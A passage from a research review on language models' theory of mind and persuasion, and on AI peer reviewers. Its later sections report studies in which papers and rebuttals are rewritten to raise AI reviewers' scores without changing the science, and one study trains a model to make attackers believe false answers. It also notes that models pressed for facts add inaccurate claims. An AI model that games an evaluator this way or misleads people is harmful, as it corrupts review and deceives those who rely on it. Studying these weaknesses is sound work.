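Moore and colleagues infer that o3 relies on learned associations, whereas people can also use a causal model of the target. They concede that their results don't identify the mechanism. o3 might struggle to plan several steps ahead or to track who knows what, or it might be poorly suited to a bot that breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. GPT-4o might also have made mistakes when it sorted the persuaders' messages into disclosures and questions for the bot.

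The last explanation can't account for much. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of 34 disclosures, so the bot must sometimes have failed to register a fact. But GPT-4o did the same job in the revealed version, where o3 won 65% of games.

A better objection is that the bot was uncooperative, since language models learn mostly from conversations in which people volunteer what matters. However, models also question people poorly in friendlier settings. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested how well models could help a user work out what to buy. No model recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended the conversation too early, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something users had already made clear.

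The most informative evidence on this point comes from the 2025 study by Moore and colleagues, which tested several variants of the hidden game. In the standard version, o1-preview rarely asked for everything it needed. It disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5.

- They added a hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences. This didn't raise the success rate.
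- They showed the model one complete game in which the persuader asked first and then disclosed the minimum. Success rose from 20% to 60%.
- They replaced free conversation with a fixed format in which the model had to choose, on every turn, between asking and disclosing. Success rose to 80%, about the same as when the model could see the target's mind.

Each variant had only 20 games, and o1-preview is an older model than o3, but the gains are large. They suggest that o1-preview could use the answers but tended not to ask for them. Models without o1-preview's extended reasoning also asked more questions in these variants but didn't win more often, so asking alone isn't enough.

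Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is part of theory of mind, because only someone with a working model of other people would realise what was missing from it. That seems right about human psychology, since a person who needed a reminder on every turn that others have preferences would seem to lack something important. But under this definition, "no planning theory of mind" is a claim about the model's default behaviour, which a developer who wants a more perceptive persuader can change.

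Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for the causal picture more directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often didn't fit its inferences about what they were thinking. This is what one would expect from a collection of associations, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

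Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the inner workings of the open model Qwen2.5-14B as it answered questions about false beliefs like Sally's. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The same pattern appeared when the question concerned an out-of-date photograph, which has no mind. The model therefore seems to pass the classic test with general machinery for handling outdated information. It could still have a causal picture of minds elsewhere, but passing the test is poor evidence for one.

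*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes predicting another agent (literal theory of mind) from acting on that prediction (functional theory of mind). *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a significant gap between models' scores on story-based tests and their performance in live conversations.

### Changing beliefs without talking

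*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more favourable picture of what models can do. In this study, models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around a simulated building. For example, the goal might be that Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, when it is really in reception. The solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception while she can't see. This reverses the Sally test, because the model has to produce the false belief instead of predicting its effects.

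Harder goals combined several beliefs or concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs. Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models and divided the same tasks among 40 people. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%, while two small, older Claude models almost never succeeded. The other four models therefore had a substantial ability to plan around what others would come to believe.

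The comparison with people is imperfect because people dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text. People used pictures because they had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, even though the tasks had the same logic. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on associations between words than on one general ability.

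These results don't contradict o3's failure in MindGames, because in this task a model can work out what every character believes without asking. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have observed, so it only has to keep careful track. The task is therefore closer to the revealed version of MindGames, in which o1-preview won 78% of games and o3 won 65%. Both studies suggest that reasoning models are good at working out how to change someone's mind when they don't first have to find out what that person thinks.

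Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. GPT-5 did about equally well in both formats, but often succeeded on different tasks. In 74 cases it failed the questions but succeeded at the actions, and in 62 it answered the questions correctly but failed at the actions. A wrong answer about a character's beliefs therefore did not reliably show that GPT-5 was unable to produce those beliefs. Researchers who test models only with questions can underestimate or overestimate this ability.

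### Newer models and hidden minds

No published study seems to have repeated MindGames with models from late 2026, so o3's 6% may well be out of date. The nearest test of newer models is *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026). In its task, an attacker tries to learn private information, such as which team an employee named Diana works in, and the model has to make the attacker believe a false answer. The attacker already knows part of the truth, but the model doesn't know which part. If the attacker knows that Diana works in Operations, they will know the model is lying if it places her in another division, but may believe it if it names the wrong team within Operations.

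Even when instructed to reason about the attacker's beliefs, Gemini 3 Pro fooled attackers with prior knowledge only 34% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 27%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly estimated what the attacker knew in fewer than half of cases. These percentages can't be compared with those from MindGames, because the tasks differ and the attackers here were language models, not people. But they suggest that strong models still had trouble working out what another party knows or believes in the spring of 2026.

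Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it only for correctly estimating the attacker's knowledge, its success at fooling attackers rose from 13% to 41%. When they rewarded it only for fooling attackers, the share of its estimates that were correct rose from 13% to 35%. With both rewards, it beat Gemini 3 Pro by 8 percentage points. It had learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew, which o3 and o1-preview mostly failed to do in MindGames.

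The results from Xiao and colleagues complicate the idea that persuading the other side and modelling it are separate abilities. Across the methods they compared, accuracy about the attacker's knowledge and success at fooling the attacker had an average correlation of 0.92. A correlation over so few methods could be misleading, but in training, improving either ability also improved the other.

The difference probably comes from the targets. Xiao and colleagues instructed their attackers to compare every answer with what they already knew and to lose trust when something didn't fit. Moore and colleagues' human targets had little to check o3's claims against. If this is right, modelling the target helps a persuader most when the target knows enough to catch mistakes, as an expert reviewer would, and less when the reviewer, like Moore and colleagues' targets, knows little about the topic.

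### What authors can find out from a reviewer

Writing a rebuttal falls somewhere between the hidden and revealed versions of MindGames, because authors can see a reviewer's objections but often not the reasons behind them.

o3's strong results in the revealed version might look like an argument for giving a model a reviewer profile. But in the revealed version, the experimenters supplied true information that the persuader had no other way to see. RebuttalAgent works out its profile from a review it has already read, so the profile contains no new information and may be wrong. NeurIPS's pilot, in which area chairs tell authors which concerns are critical, is a closer equivalent, because the information comes from someone who can ask the reviewer.

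Authors can ask questions too, but they get few chances. ICML's three turns leave room for about one question and answer. The question has to fit in the rebuttal alongside everything else the authors want to say, and the reviewer may not answer it. In MindGames, people had eight messages per game and asked the bot roughly six questions, but still lost most games.

Without an answer, authors can try to cover every possibility, for instance by explaining how their method differs from each of the four papers the reviewer might have in mind. This is closer to o3's approach. It uses up space, and it can backfire if one of those papers is new to the reviewer and looks uncomfortably similar. (Unlike a player in MindGames, though, the authors may owe the reviewer that information anyway.)

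RebuttalAgent has no step for deciding whether to ask the reviewer a question first. The results with o1-preview suggest that adding one could help, at least at conferences that allow a second message. If a reviewer complains vaguely about novelty, the model could ask which earlier work they have in mind and save the detailed comparison for the second message.

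## Does fitting an argument to its audience change more minds?

Fitting an argument to its audience seems to change slightly more minds, but in the largest study of people it mattered much less than how many facts the argument contained. Researchers have reported bigger gains from training a model to track its opponent's objections, although the opponents were other language models.

### A persuader that keeps track of objections

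In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models, with about three billion parameters each, to argue with larger ones over controversial claims. Before every turn, two extra components, which the paper calls theory of mind modules, add information about the opponent to the persuader's prompt.

The counterclaim predictor is an instruction to the persuader to argue the other side and list the strongest reasons for it. Three of these reasons go into the prompt. The list depends only on the topic, so it is the same for every opponent. The tailoring comes from the attitude predictor, a small neural network that uses the conversation so far to estimate how far this opponent agrees with each reason, on a five-point scale. Han, Liu and You trained the network on the answers an opponent model gave when asked directly. It picked the right point on the scale 60% of the time, compared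 with 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for guessing.

In one example, the persuader argues against the office of US vice president. According to the added information, the opponent firmly believes that the vice president matters as first in line to the presidency (7 out of 8), but is undecided about the importance of the tie-breaking vote in the Senate (4 out of 8). The persuader can then concentrate on the Senate vote, where it has a better chance of changing the opponent's mind.

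The persuader learns through reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on how far the opponent moves. After each exchange, the opponent rates its agreement with the claim ($a$) and with the opposite claim ($b$), each from 0 to 4. It rates both because language models sometimes agree with a statement and its negation. The overall agreement score is

$$S = 0.5+\frac{a-b}{8}$$

If the score goes from $S$ to $S'$, the main part of the reward is

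$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S'-S}{1-S} & \text{if } S'\ge S\\[2ex] \dfrac{S'-S}{S} & \text{if } S'<S\end{cases}$$

Moving an opponent from 0.25 to 0.5 earns a third of a point, while moving one from 0.5 to 0.75 earns half a point. Han, Liu and You chose this scoring rule because they expect the final gains in agreement to be the hardest to win. Smaller terms penalise repetition, excessive length and bad formatting.

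The table shows how far each persuader moved three opponents' agreement, in percentage points, averaged over three sets of topics. The small persuaders trained only against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
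| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning only | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 39.4%, compares the Qwen version of ToMAP with GPT-4o (17.48 against 12.54). GPT-4o is a much larger model but was not trained for this task, so the figure combines the benefits of the modules and of training. Reinforcement learning alone is a fairer baseline, and the modules improved on it by about 20% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. The choice of starting model mattered more than the modules, since Llama without them scored higher than Qwen with them.

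The modules helped most against the opponent the persuaders had trained on. The Qwen persuader did slightly worse with them against Llama-3.1-8B. It did much better with them against Phi-4, but only because reinforcement learning alone had made it worse than the untrained model.

### Does ToMAP use what it knows about the opponent?

Fitting an argument to its audience helps to some extent. When Han, Liu and You removed the trained Qwen persuader's information about its audience, its average against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 19.2 to 14.5, about the level of the version that never had the modules. This is better evidence than RebuttalAgent's developers have for their reviewer profile, because only the information changed, not the model. A persuader also has to learn to use the information. Adding it to the prompts of untrained models raised the averages of GPT-4o and Gemma-3 by at most about 1.5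 points and did not help Qwen2.5-3B or DeepSeek-R1.

The gain seems to depend on knowing which objections the particular opponent takes seriously. A version trained with a list of likely objections, but without estimates of how much the opponent agreed with them, averaged only 11.9, less than with reinforcement learning alone.

However, when Han, Liu and You replaced the estimates with the opponent's real answers, the average rose only from 19.2 to 19.4. They take this as a sign that the predictor is good, but it gets four answers in ten wrong. Perhaps a persuader needs only a rough idea of the opponent's views, or perhaps any set of scores would help by giving the persuader something to focus on. Training a version with scrambled scores would show which is right, but the paper reports no such test.

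None of these experiments tested whether the arguments persuaded humans. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and guessed the opponent's final opinion, and their guesses matched the opponent's own report 78% of the time. That makes the reports more believable, but it does not show whether the same arguments would have persuaded the experts. The opponents were also models instructed to start out opposed, and a model playing a sceptic may give way more easily than a sceptical person.

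### GPT-4 with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on people. In it, 900 Americans held ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4 and defended a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, human and machine, could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments.

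Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent changed, relative to debating a person who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
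| A person with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Only the first of these is statistically significant. Testing whether the personal data made the difference requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was also significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and the correct value was 0.07. The odds were 49% higher with personal data than without, but the confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a very large benefit from none, and Salvi and colleagues say in the correction that it doesn't settle whether personalisation helps.

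Each version of GPT-4 took part in about 150 debates, which is too few for a comparison of this kind. Salvi and colleagues also found no real difference in writing style between the two versions. They hypothesize that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise, which is what one would want from tailoring.

### Seventy-seven thousand participants

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a much larger study, measured how far language models could move people's political opinions. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, though some took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

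Some of the models received information about the person they were trying to persuade. In the first experiment, this was the person's initial rating and written explanation. The later experiments added nine items such as age, education, ideology and party, and used them in training as well as in conversation. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Each method added less than one point.

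Most other changes had larger effects, in one direction or the other.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |
| Telling it to present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 |
| Telling it to appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Telling it to draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |
| Choosing each reply with a trained scorer (open models) | +2.32 |
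| Choosing each reply with a trained scorer (commercial models) | +0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one 200-word message | +2.94 |

The three rows that begin with "Telling" compare each instruction with a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to someone's values and drawing out their views both fit an argument to its audience, and both did worse than the simple request. One likely reason is that asking questions leaves less room for factual claims. In the third experiment, models that began by drawing people out made about two factual claims per conversation, while those that focused on evidence made about 22. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these strategies may suit human persuaders better, for example because people see a machine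 as less empathic.

The trained scorer is a version of GPT-4o that learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and used the one with the highest score. Because the scorer read the conversation so far, it may also have tailored the replies, by giving higher scores to those that suited what the person had just said. With the open models, it also tended to give higher scores to replies that made more factual claims.

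### Do the two studies disagree?

Before the correction, the study by Salvi and colleagues looked like strong evidence for tailoring, while the one by Hackenburg and colleagues looked like evidence that it hardly matters. Much of this conflict came from their different comparison groups. The 81% figure compares GPT-4, given personal data, with people who had none, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people in general. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had the information with models that didn't. The same comparison in the debates gives a result too imprecise to contradict 0.43 points.

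The designs differ as well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which leaves room for one argument, so choosing the right one could matter a lot. The models in the larger study had up to ten turns and could work through every argument they had. If this is the explanation, tailoring should help most when space is short, though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

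Earlier work fits the smaller estimate. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4 messages tailored to a reader's personal attributes were no more persuasive than generic ones, which were already persuasive. This held however many attributes the messages used. Perhaps the best case for a policy depends little on who is reading it, or perhaps GPT-4 was poor at predicting what particular groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that this doesn't rule out effective AI tailoring, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

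*Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that a debating model that personalised its arguments did worse than fixed written arguments, while one that combined personalisation with fabricated statistics did better than them. A model that used statistics without personalisation did about as well as the fixed arguments. So personalisation may help when an argument has striking content to personalise, but the combined version also used several models working together, which could also have improved its results.

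### When tailoring can help

Tailoring can only work if different people respond best to different arguments. In an invented example, an audience has two equal groups. Argument A moves the first group by 10 points and the second by 8, while argument B moves them by 7 and 9. Using A on everyone gives an average of 9. Giving each group its best argument gives 9.5, so tailoring adds only half a point even with perfect knowledge of the audience.

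Now suppose the persuader guesses each person's group correctly three times out of four. The first group moves by $0.75\times10+0.25\times7=9.25$ points on average, and the second by $0.75\times9+0.25\times8=8.75$. The overall average is 9, the same as with no tailoring. When people differ this little, tailoring with less accurate guesses would persuade them less than not tailoring at all.

Hackenburg and colleagues think their results support theories that people differ only a little in how they respond to political messages. A fact that moves a Conservative tends to move a Labour voter in the same direction. This needn't be true of everything people argue about.

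### More facts, and more of them wrong

Tailoring explains little of these models' persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues' best explanation is the number of factual claims the models make. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across their experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

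They then checked 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to present many facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. In the open models, choosing replies with the trained scorer lowered accuracy by about two points.

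Training the open models to imitate successful conversations had the opposite result. It made them nearly five points more accurate but no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far a persuader could move people with every advantage combined. Their most persuasive conversations moved people by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 factual claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

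This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. Because the drop was so small, this was a weak test of how well deliberate lies could persuade. But among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. A model pressed to produce facts seems to run short of accurate ones and add inaccurate ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots make more factual errors when they argue for right-wing positions.

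A model that writes rebuttals could fall into the same pattern. If it is rewarded for specific, well-supported replies, it could learn to add specifics that aren't in the paper. Political claims are at least easy to look up, but a web search won't verify a rebuttal's claim that a method converged faster in an additional experiment.

### Written disputes outside the laboratory

Participants in these studies were paid to take part and had little reason to defend their opinions. The Reddit forum r/changemyview is closer to a rebuttal in this respect. Its users post an opinion they hold, invite others to argue against it, and say publicly if someone has changed their mind. As in peer review, the person who raised the point decides whether the reply has answered it. (ToMAP's training topics come from this forum.)

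In April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting comments there written by language models. For some of these comments, a model first guessed the user's traits, such as age, gender and political leaning, from their earlier posts. Users hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with a machine. The researchers said they couldn't have run a realistic test otherwise, and that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project. The moderators replied that people had come to the forum to talk to other people. After the complaint, the researchers decided not to publish.

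Their draft reported that the comments changed minds much more often than human comments did, but it never went through peer review, so it is poor evidence about tailoring. Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, asked participants for consent beforehand and told them afterwards whether they had debated a machine. Han, Liu and You argue against persuasion experiments that conceal the use of AI, because they may change opinions irreversibly. A hidden trial on reviewers would raise the same objection, and it would also affect other people's papers.

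Consumer complaints provide some field evidence with real money at stake. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to the companies involved. Complaints that a language model had probably helped to write were more likely to win some form of relief. The correlation alone proves little, because people who use such tools may also have better cases or be more persistent. But Shin and Kim also ran separate experiments, which supported an effect of the writing itself. They suggest that the models improve many features of a text at once, so that it appeals to readers with different tastes. If so, a writer can use a model to make a complaint more persuasive without knowing anything about its reader.

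### Traits, stated objections and beliefs

"Personalised" has several meanings in this research. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), it refers to the topic of conversation, which is a real decision that the participant supplies, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. A persuader can discuss that decision without adapting its arguments to the participant.

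Most of the evidence from studies that adapt the argument to its reader concerns demographic traits, and it suggests that adapting to these traits does little to make an argument more persuasive. This hardly affects rebuttals, because authors rarely know an anonymous reviewer's age or politics, and knowing either would probably not help them defend a proof.

Authors do know the reviewer's stated objections. Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment is the closest large test of whether such knowledge helps, because some models saw the person's written reasons before the conversation began. This added 0.62 points in the larger set of conversations with GPT-4o and nothing measurable in two other comparisons. But the other models could still learn the reasons during the conversation, so the experiment measured the value of knowing them in advance, not the value of answering an objection rather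 than ignoring it. A rebuttal that ignored the objection would presumably fail, and any competent author answers it without a special system.

Ideally, RebuttalAgent's reviewer profile would also include a guess at the beliefs behind the objection. None of these studies tested that on people. ToMAP comes closest, but its attitude predictor could learn from thousands of an opponent's own answers, and authors have no comparable data on their reviewers.

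A reader's beliefs may also matter more in a rebuttal than in a political conversation. A reviewer might call a paper incremental because they have a particular older paper in mind, or because they skimmed the introduction. The right explanation might move this reviewer by 10 points and the wrong one by none. If both cases are equally likely, sending everyone the same explanation moves reviewers by 5 points on average, while using a profile that is right three times out of four to choose the explanation moves them by 7.5. The same profile didn't help in the earlier example, but here it makes the reply 50% more effective. Authors with enough space can give both explanations instead of guessing, so the profile would be most useful under a tight limit such as CoRL's single page.

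## What happens when the reviewer is also a language model?

Language models that review papers tend to raise their scores when authors confidently contradict them, even without evidence. Their scores also change with wording, even when the science stays the same. Yet their written criticism now compares well with that of paid experts. Some conferences already use AI reviews, so authors may have to persuade a language model as well as a person in their rebuttals.

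### A rebuttal with nothing in it

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers from ICLR 2025 and score them from 0 to 10. A quarter of the papers had been rejected, and the rest were split equally among the conference's three levels of acceptance. A program then answered each review with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence, and the model scored the paper again.

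The scores rose by 0.53 points on average. They rose for 81% of papers (89% of cases, according to a figure caption in the same paper) and didn't fall for any. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best accepted ones.

Human reviewers raised only 23% of scores at ICLR 2025, but this isn't comparable with the AI reviewers' 81%, because ICLR's scale didn't let human reviewers raise a score by a fraction of a point. Many of the AI reviewers' rises must have been that small. If every rise had been at least one point, the average rise across all scores would have been at least 0.81, and it was lower.

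The experiment also lacks a comparison with valid rebuttals. If a reply that really answers the criticism raises the score by 2 points, the AI reviewer can distinguish good replies from empty ones, and the 0.53-point rise from empty replies reflects a slight bias toward agreement. If a valid reply raises the score by only 0.6, the reviewer is hardly using the content of the reply, and rebuttals to it are close to pointless.

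Two more controls would help. In one, the model would reconsider its score without being given any argument, since a second look might raise scores by itself. The other would separate correct criticisms from mistaken ones, because a flat denial of a mistaken criticism is true and the reviewer is right to accept it. In an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues, language models gave way in 58% of cases when challenged. Much of this yielding did no harm, because the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15% of cases.

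Wang and colleagues ran several other tests on the same 100 papers, each time changing one thing about a paper or its description and comparing the scores.

| What changed | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Paper described as coming from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Paper described as coming from a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
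| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bolder claims in the paper itself lowered the scores slightly, so a confident tone doesn't raise scores by itself. The rebuttals probably worked for some other reason, perhaps because they contradicted the model directly. A hesitant rebuttal with no evidence would be a useful test.

### Rewording only the abstract

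Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text. Their main results cover 80 rejected conference papers, half by human authors and half generated by AI. A language model rewrote each abstract in three ways: rewording it without changing the meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, or exaggerating the contribution. In each case it tried several versions and kept the one an AI reviewer scored highest.

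An attempt counted as a success if the average score of eight new reviews was higher than before and the difference was statistically significant. About 38% of the papers succeeded when only the best of the three approaches was counted for each paper. The successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. The average gain over all the papers must be considerably smaller.

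Luck explains part of the 38%. The significance test wrongly passes about 5% of abstracts that make no difference, and choosing the best of three could raise that to about 14%. The rest looks like a real effect. For 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract is a smaller share of the text, rewriting succeeded for 20% with Gemini but only 5% (one paper) with GPT 5.4 Mini, which is what luck alone would produce.

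The rewording cost about a dollar per paper. Abstracts optimised for one model often raised another model's scores too, although less reliably. An author therefore wouldn't need to know which model a conference uses, let alone how that model assesses the paper.

### Repackaging a whole paper

More extensive changes to the presentation had larger effects. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises how a paper presents and interprets its work but leaves the experiments and numerical results alone. The system revises the paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments, asks for new reviews and keeps the revision if the new reviews are more favourable. On more than 500 recent preprints, this raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and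 GPT-5-mini.

On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues compared their system with simpler ways of revising.

| Method of revision | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one round of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper, with no attempt to game the reviewer | +0.90 | +0.55 |
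| The full system | +1.53 | +1.02 |

An author could therefore get more than half of the gain just by repeatedly revising in response to AI reviews, without intending to manipulate anybody. But when a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments, such as having only one dataset, its score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

Yang and colleagues describe one paper that proposed a quality measure for embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent texts or images) and tested it on two datasets. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after the revisions. The first review said that the paper "addresses a genuine gap", while the later one called it the first to address "a fundamental gap", echoing the revised paper's praise of itself. The reviewer had also complained that there were only two datasets. The revised paper described them as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer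 then listed the same two datasets as a strength.

Yang and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often AI reviewers repeat a paper's self-praise. The revised paper also included a new formal proposition with a proof. Yang and colleagues count this as a change in presentation because it restates a known relationship, but some reviewers might reasonably give a little credit for spelling it out.

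Both RebuttalAgent and the repackaging system start by estimating what the reviewer thinks of the paper, but only the repackaging system can then check whether its estimate led to a better review. Authors have one or two chances to answer a human reviewer but can try dozens of versions on an AI reviewer, so trial and error can replace much of the theory of mind a persuader would otherwise need.

### Rhetoric and the starting score

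*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* reports more mixed results. Its 120 ICLR 2026 submissions varied widely in quality, and two language models rewrote each one in opposite directions along six dimensions of style. For example, one version stated the paper's novelty more assertively and another more cautiously. Five AI reviewers then scored the rewrites.

Emphasis on the paper's evidence affected scores most. Stressing the reported comparisons raised scores by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered scores by 0.30. Cautious claims of novelty lowered scores by 0.35 points, while assertive ones raised them by 0.19. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentences made almost no difference. These effects are much smaller than the 1.21 points from repackaging, probably in large part because most of the rewrites weren't selected for their scores.

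Telling the reviewers not to reward presentation didn't solve the problem. Scores were 1.36 points lower on average under these stricter instructions, but stressing the evidence raised them by 0.38 points, compared with 0.20 under the standard instructions.

Whether a paper's score rose or fell depended strongly on its starting score. Papers that first scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points when the rewrite stressed their evidence, while papers that first scored between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. This does not necessarily mean that rhetoric helps weak papers and harms strong ones.

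A simpler explanation is that the starting scores were partly luck. The study collected about 42,000 reviews of 4,200 manuscripts from five reviewers under two sets of instructions, or roughly one review for each combination. As with human reviewers, an unusually high or low score will tend to be followed by one closer to the average.

The results for GPT-5 mini fit this explanation. When one of the models rewrote papers that had first scored 8 to 10, their scores fell by 0.77 points with assertive claims of novelty and by 1.81 with cautious claims. Papers that had first scored 6 or 7 rose by 0.54 with assertive claims and fell by 0.05 with cautious ones. Assertive claims did better in both groups, but the high starting scores fell either way, so comparing the two rewritten versions with each other measures the effect of rhetoric better than comparing either with the original.

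The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' finding that rewording succeeded for more than half of the papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but for less than 30% of borderline papers. Luck should matter less here, though, because each paper's starting score was an average of eight reviews.

### Don't clearer papers deserve higher scores?

Some of these gains may be deserved, because a reviewer who can't follow a paper can't give it full credit. Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can legitimately improve a review, but argue that the changes went further than clarity could justify, since describing two datasets differently doesn't make them more adequate.

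Li and colleagues give a more general answer. In their study, new abstracts raised the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation, although the experiments and methods were the same. If the AI reviewers had been rewarding better writing, the presentation score would probably have risen most. The new abstracts also weren't more fluent, at least by a standard statistical measure.

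This is fairly convincing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A better abstract can help a reader see what an experiment was for, which could justify a higher score for contribution. It is harder to see why it should raise the score for soundness when the reviewer has the whole method. Yang and colleagues themselves say there is no clear line between clarification and manipulation, because the same edit can describe one paper fairly and oversell another.

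A good test would have experts score the original and revised versions without knowing which was which. If their scores also rose by about a point, the AI reviewers would be responding to something that people value too. If the experts' scores stayed the same, the evidence of manipulation would be much stronger.

### Wrong numbers and nearly unchanged scores

An AI reviewer's score can also stay nearly the same when it should drop. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 100. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points.

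For the two smaller models, this drop was less than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper (3.8 to 4.8 points). For Opus, the largest model, the drop exceeded that difference by about one point.

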